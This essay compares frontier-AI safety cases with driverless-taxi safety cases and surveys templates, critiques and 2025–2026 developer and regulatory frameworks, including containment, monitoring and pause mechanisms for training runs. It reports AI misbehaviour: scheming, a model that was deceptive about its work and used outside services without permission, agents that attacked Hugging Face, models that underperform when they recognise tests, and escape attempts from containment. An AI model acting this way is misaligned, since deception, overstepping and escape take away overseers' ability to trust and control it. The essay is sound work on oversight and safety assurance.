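A delivery robot that weighs 20 kg and moves at walking pace comes close to supporting an inability argument, because it could hardly kill anyone by running into them. A driverless taxi can't support one, because a two-tonne car at 50 km/h can easily kill. Deference has no counterpart in driving, so the taxi's safety case has to rely on trustworthiness, which here means good driving, and perhaps on control, which here means an independent checker.

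Clymer and colleagues expect developers to depend more on the later arguments as models become more capable. The quality of the last argument, which relies on AI advisers, is therefore important, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that an AI adviser's judgement is worth much if the adviser was trained on the same data as the model it assesses.

### The cyber inability argument, step by step

The most detailed early template is *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (2024), by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at AISI. It uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation to argue that a model lacks the ability to create unacceptable cyber risk. The writer of a safety case identifies risk models (ways the model could contribute to serious damage), derives proxy tasks from them, defines the conditions for testing the model on those tasks, and connects the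 results to the main claim. The table follows this sequence for one risk model, with invented details.

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk in its planned deployment | All the claims below |
| Risk models | The list covers every serious way it could add to the risk, such as helping a novice attack a hospital | Experts' judgement |
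| Proxy tasks | A model that could give the novice enough help could also solve some of these 60 exercises | Experts' judgement of what a real attack requires |
| Test conditions | The model had tools and prompts at least as good as the novice would have | Comparison with known attackers |
| Results | The model solved none of the 60 exercises | Evaluation |

Only the last claim rests directly on an evaluation. The others rest on judgements about what the evaluation means, and the main claim fails if any of those judgements is wrong. A model might fail every exercise and still help the novice by writing an email that tricks a nurse into revealing a password. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the four supporting claims may be only 60% sure that all of them hold.

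Retries weaken the argument further. If a model fails all 60 exercises, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The exercises should therefore be clearly easier than a real attack, and the test should allow as many attempts as an attacker could make. The evaluator also has to rule out that the model recognised the test and performed below its ability.

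Developers can no longer argue that the strongest models lack dangerous cyber capabilities, since OpenAI has concluded that Astra has critical ones. A developer of such a model has to base its safety case on its safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how. Red teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and the developer uses a quantitative model to estimate how many people that effort would deter.

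Suppose 200 people a year would use an unguarded model to attempt a serious attack and 5% would succeed, which makes ten successful attacks a year. If evading the safeguards takes 50 hours and only a tenth of the attackers persist, the expected number falls to one. If somebody then publishes a method that takes an hour and 90% persist, the number rises to nine. The developer can keep measuring the effort after release, so the estimate works like one of the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. The share of people who give up is much harder to measure, because nobody can survey would-be attackers.

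### The general-purpose model's case in the taxi's form

The company that sells the chat product and the agent can try to write a top claim in the same form as the taxi company's.

| Entry | Driverless taxis | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software version, cars, remote assistants | Model version, tools, safeguards |
| Setting of use | The ODD | Blank, or an assumption that people will use the model much as they did last month |
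| Harm | Serious crashes | A few listed catastrophes; the rest is blank |
| Acceptable rate | Two per million hours | Blank for almost everything |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the last entry. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal group. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but only after assessing that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In aviation, by contrast, a competitor's removal of its fire extinguishers would not entitle an airline to a lower standard of fire protection.

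The blanks become more troublesome when the company divides the claim into branches.

| Branch | Limit | Main evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | Blank | Sampled conversations, tests with vulnerable users | Injuries that somebody traces to an answer |
| Deliberate misuse | Successful attacks per year, if the company is willing to state a number | Inability tests, or red teaming of safeguards | A published way around the safeguards |
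| Agents leaving their authorised scope | Blank | Permission checks, replayed tasks, monitoring | A breach that an outsider discovers |
| Theft of the model | Blank | Security audits | A stolen copy |
| Harms not listed | Assumed to be small | None | Any new kind of harm |

The taxi company's branches may also be incomplete, but crashes from an unlisted cause still appear in its total crash count, so the company can see that its branches don't add up to the total. The model company has no equivalent total, because a harm missing from its list is usually missing from its records too.

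A pharmacy chain could complete much more of the table for its medication assistant. The setting would be customers' questions about medicines, and the harm would be injury from a dangerous answer. Suppose the chain accepts one dangerous answer in 100,000. The assistant omits the kidney warning from 2% of its answers about ibuprofen doses, and 5% of the people asking have kidney disease. One in 1,000 of these answers is then dangerous, which is 100 times the limit, so the claim is false for ibuprofen and the chain knows what to correct. The general chat product could have the same fault, but its company has no limit to compare it with.

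### The critique from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this literature borrows the safety case without most of the practice behind it. They point out that Clymer's and Buhl's papers justify the method by its record in other industries. That justification no longer applies if developers don't adopt the techniques that produced the record. They also note that none of the work on their illustrative list had been formally peer reviewed.

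Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Safety engineers start a case when they begin designing a system and maintain the case until they retire the system. In the frontier AI literature, the argument usually begins when a finished model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aero engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds into it is only one part of the case. They would want a model's case to explain decisions made before and during training, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data.

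The comparison with an engine has limits, because an engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade will behave, while a model's developer mostly has to test the model to find out what filtering its training data achieved. Frontier developers will therefore depend on late testing more than engine makers do. A record of earlier decisions would still help when a test fails, because it would show the developer what to reconsider.

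The cyber inability template includes the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Such an argument would be hard to supply because testers can show only that a model fails at attacks they have already thought of, which excludes novel ones.

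**Hazards.** The literature concentrates on catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known problem, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard. It would be strange to count it as one only when the expected damage reached billions of dollars. A model trained to please its users might agree with a woman who has kidney disease that she can safely double her dose. Clymer's definition would exclude that answer from the safety case.

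*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI, implies that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a dangerous and poorly understood system needs a careful organisation around it. Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars supports their view.

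Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers examine a risk case, which sets out why the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object, less persuasively, that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But reviewing both cases would counter the bias that Leveson described, regardless of that history.

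### A worked alternative and the BIG argument

Feakins and colleagues offer a partial safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They break this goal down by two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developer's aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue separately about controls during development, during deployment and after deployment.

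For weapons, their example of risk reduction has four steps:

1. Identify the source. The model learned about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all the relevant material.
2. Train the model on human preferences so that it declines dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. Add deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
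4. Have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept what remains. This includes side effects, such as the flattery that training on human approval can encourage.

They also recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and who is responsible for dealing with it. Developers already publish much of this information in system cards and research posts. A log would put it in one place and show which hazards no one has dealt with.

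As an example of risk reduction, they cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo used deliberative alignment to cut scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. These rates come from tests, but if 1% also applied to an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day, it would scheme 100 times a day. A risk owner would need to know what the agent could do in those tasks to judge whether that was acceptable.

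Feakins and colleagues recognise that multiplying likelihood by severity is difficult when there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, because the severity appears infinite. They turn to a British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which allows a developer to stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This does not seem to solve the problem, because if the harm has no upper limit, no cost of reducing it is grossly disproportionate.

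British regulators also apply the principle within fixed limits. The Health and Safety Executive normally treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, however expensive it would be to reduce. Frontier AI has no such agreed limit, and the safety case by Feakins and colleagues does not propose one. The case covers two of many possible hazardous events, leaves some elements for later development, and specifies the setting only in general terms. Their alternative improves on the earlier templates by covering the system's whole life, but it would leave most of the blanks in the general-purpose model's table unfilled.

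*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, mainly at York, provides a broader structure. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded:

- A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and states the trade-offs between them.
- An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts, so that a reader can trace who is responsible for what.
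- A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

The BIG argument places the safety case for a frontier model inside a wider case for the system that uses it. For the medication assistant, the chain's case would cover its customers, pharmacists and stored health records, and would use the developer's case for the model as partial support. The wider case therefore includes the setting, which Buhl and her co-authors had left out. For a public chat product, however, the developer has to write the wider case itself, and it knows little about what users will do.

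### Replies, and a different doubt

Some of the omissions were deliberate. Anthropic described its 2024 drafts as sketches of an argument's structure and said that a full case "could easily be hundreds of pages long". It also wanted a case that would ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training a model as well as from deploying it. Clymer and colleagues noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. The example case for misuse safeguards includes monitoring after deployment.

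These replies show that the literature considers the rest of a model's life cycle, but not that it does so in enough detail. Mentioning that a framework could cover training is not the same as writing the safety argument for it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, raises a more basic objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning, a worry he shares with Leveson. He would prefer companies to collect and report the evidence about risk, whether or not it suggests that their models are safe.

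Feakins and colleagues treat this as support for their own criticism, because they also want developers to gather evidence about risk throughout development. But they think a properly made safety case would solve the problem, while Greenblatt thinks the required conclusion causes it. The Nimrod case gives some support to each view. The engineers did the work badly, as Feakins and colleagues would expect, but partly because everyone already believed the aircraft was safe.

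Greenblatt's proposal also has a drawback, because a risk report can list alarming facts without anyone having to decide whether they rule out a release. A safety case at least requires the developer to commit to a claim that critics can try to refute. A regulator could ask for the report first, then a safety case in which the developer has to account for everything in the report.

### What developers and regulators use now

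Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs safeguards and an accompanying safety case, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could do advanced AI research.

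Google DeepMind researchers also published part of such an argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They used five evaluations of a model's ability to evade oversight and eleven of its understanding of its own situation, and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Their argument has the main parts of an engineering safety case, but it covers only one hazard and its top claim has no numerical limit. The framework leaves the decision on release to Google.

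Anthropic has moved towards risk reports. In 2025 it published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work or its customers' work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its Responsible Scaling Policy and required outside review of them in some circumstances.

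The pilot is closer to a safety case than its name suggests, because it argues for a conclusion and considers how the models are used. It has no preset risk limit, so the reader learns that Anthropic considers the risk very low but not what level would be too high. METR's review is useful evidence that an independent reviewer has tried to find fault with the argument, but METR cannot stop a release, whereas the California DMV can refuse a permit.

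Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In it, they must describe the model, justify in detail why its systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is unusually good because it makes developers record in advance what would prove them wrong.

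The report therefore contains the core of a safety case, though the Code largely lets the developer choose the form of the argument. The Code also normally calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can ask for more information, evaluate a model itself, and ultimately have it withdrawn from the market. Unlike a taxi company, which needs the DMV's approval first, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

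**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers California's law as well as the EU Code, and includes model reports and input from outside experts. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal deployments only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Since September, most of OpenAI's discussion of safety cases has been about the training run, a stage before deployment.

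### Arguing about training

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

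The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test environment, so a safety case written for their release would have come too late. Driving has no close counterpart to this risk, because a taxi company can train its network on recorded journeys in a data centre without endangering anyone. The danger starts when the company puts the network in a car, and California requires a permit before it can test that car on public roads. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development, but only for systems at the Critical level. The new guidelines apply to any frontier reinforcement learning run.

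The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main technical measures:

- **Alignment:** Developers check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in the tasks. They track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run. Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it.
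- **Containment:** Developers repeatedly attack their own isolated environments, using versions of the model that is in training.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call, and can pause the run. Developers keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposes that several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that each be able to veto the training run. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run should also consider its safety case and how they responded to any incidents. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output,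 such as to generate training data or grade other models.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job at OpenAI that involved agents had to be linked to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identification number and, whenever the job requests output from a model, checks whether it may continue. If the service fails, it refuses every request. A company could use a similar system to keep a taxi parked unless its safety case was up to date. But software can only check that someone has approved a case, and they may have done so without reading the relevant reports, as QinetiQ did with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

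OpenAI said later that month that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. To test the containment of its research environment against the kind of system it has to hold, the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The reviewers named for training runs also all work for OpenAI. The company has real internal checks, but outsiders do not have to approve a training run or the argument for it.

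OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because testing showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and at times pressed ahead with tasks or used outside services without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is how counter-evidence should affect a safety case. OpenAI still hopes to train the same base model further, so it is still an open question whether the next run will be safe.

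It is hard to make a safety case for training because the system keeps changing. Suppose a model attempts ten million tasks between two safety checks and tries to leave its environment during one of those tasks. If the containment stops 99% of such attempts, OpenAI could expect one escape per hundred checks. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If leaving the environment helps the model score well, the attempts could rise to one in 100,000 tasks, and the same containment would then allow one escape per check. A rate measured early in training can be badly wrong later, even if nobody has changed the code.

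Developers can get some evidence from smaller runs. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. Nuclear engineers also bring a new reactor to full power in stages. They have well-tested physics to connect one stage to the next, whereas OpenAI says AI safety cases are less rigorous because of unpredictable new complexity.

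A separate case for training also creates the kind of division that Feakins and colleagues object to. They want one argument that follows a model from design to retirement, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A training team could show that its run was well contained yet still hand over a model that was hard to monitor in use. OpenAI's staged reviews could prevent this if each team has to examine the previous stage's case.

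In thezvi's view, a developer that followed all the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice but would still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that any list of the remaining risks will miss some. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when the safeguards stop it. The same rule would help vehicle regulators, since those in California learn more from a taxi that almost enters a closed lane than from one that never comes near it.

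Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The delay provides time to gather evidence, but neither measure sets a standard the evidence must meet before work can go ahead.

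The acceptable rate of harm is unspecified for training, as it is for deployment. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complains that OpenAI assumes its training must take place and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI should guarantee not to interfere with other organisations' systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if it might be catastrophic. Hugging Face had no chance to accept or refuse the risk before the agents arrived.
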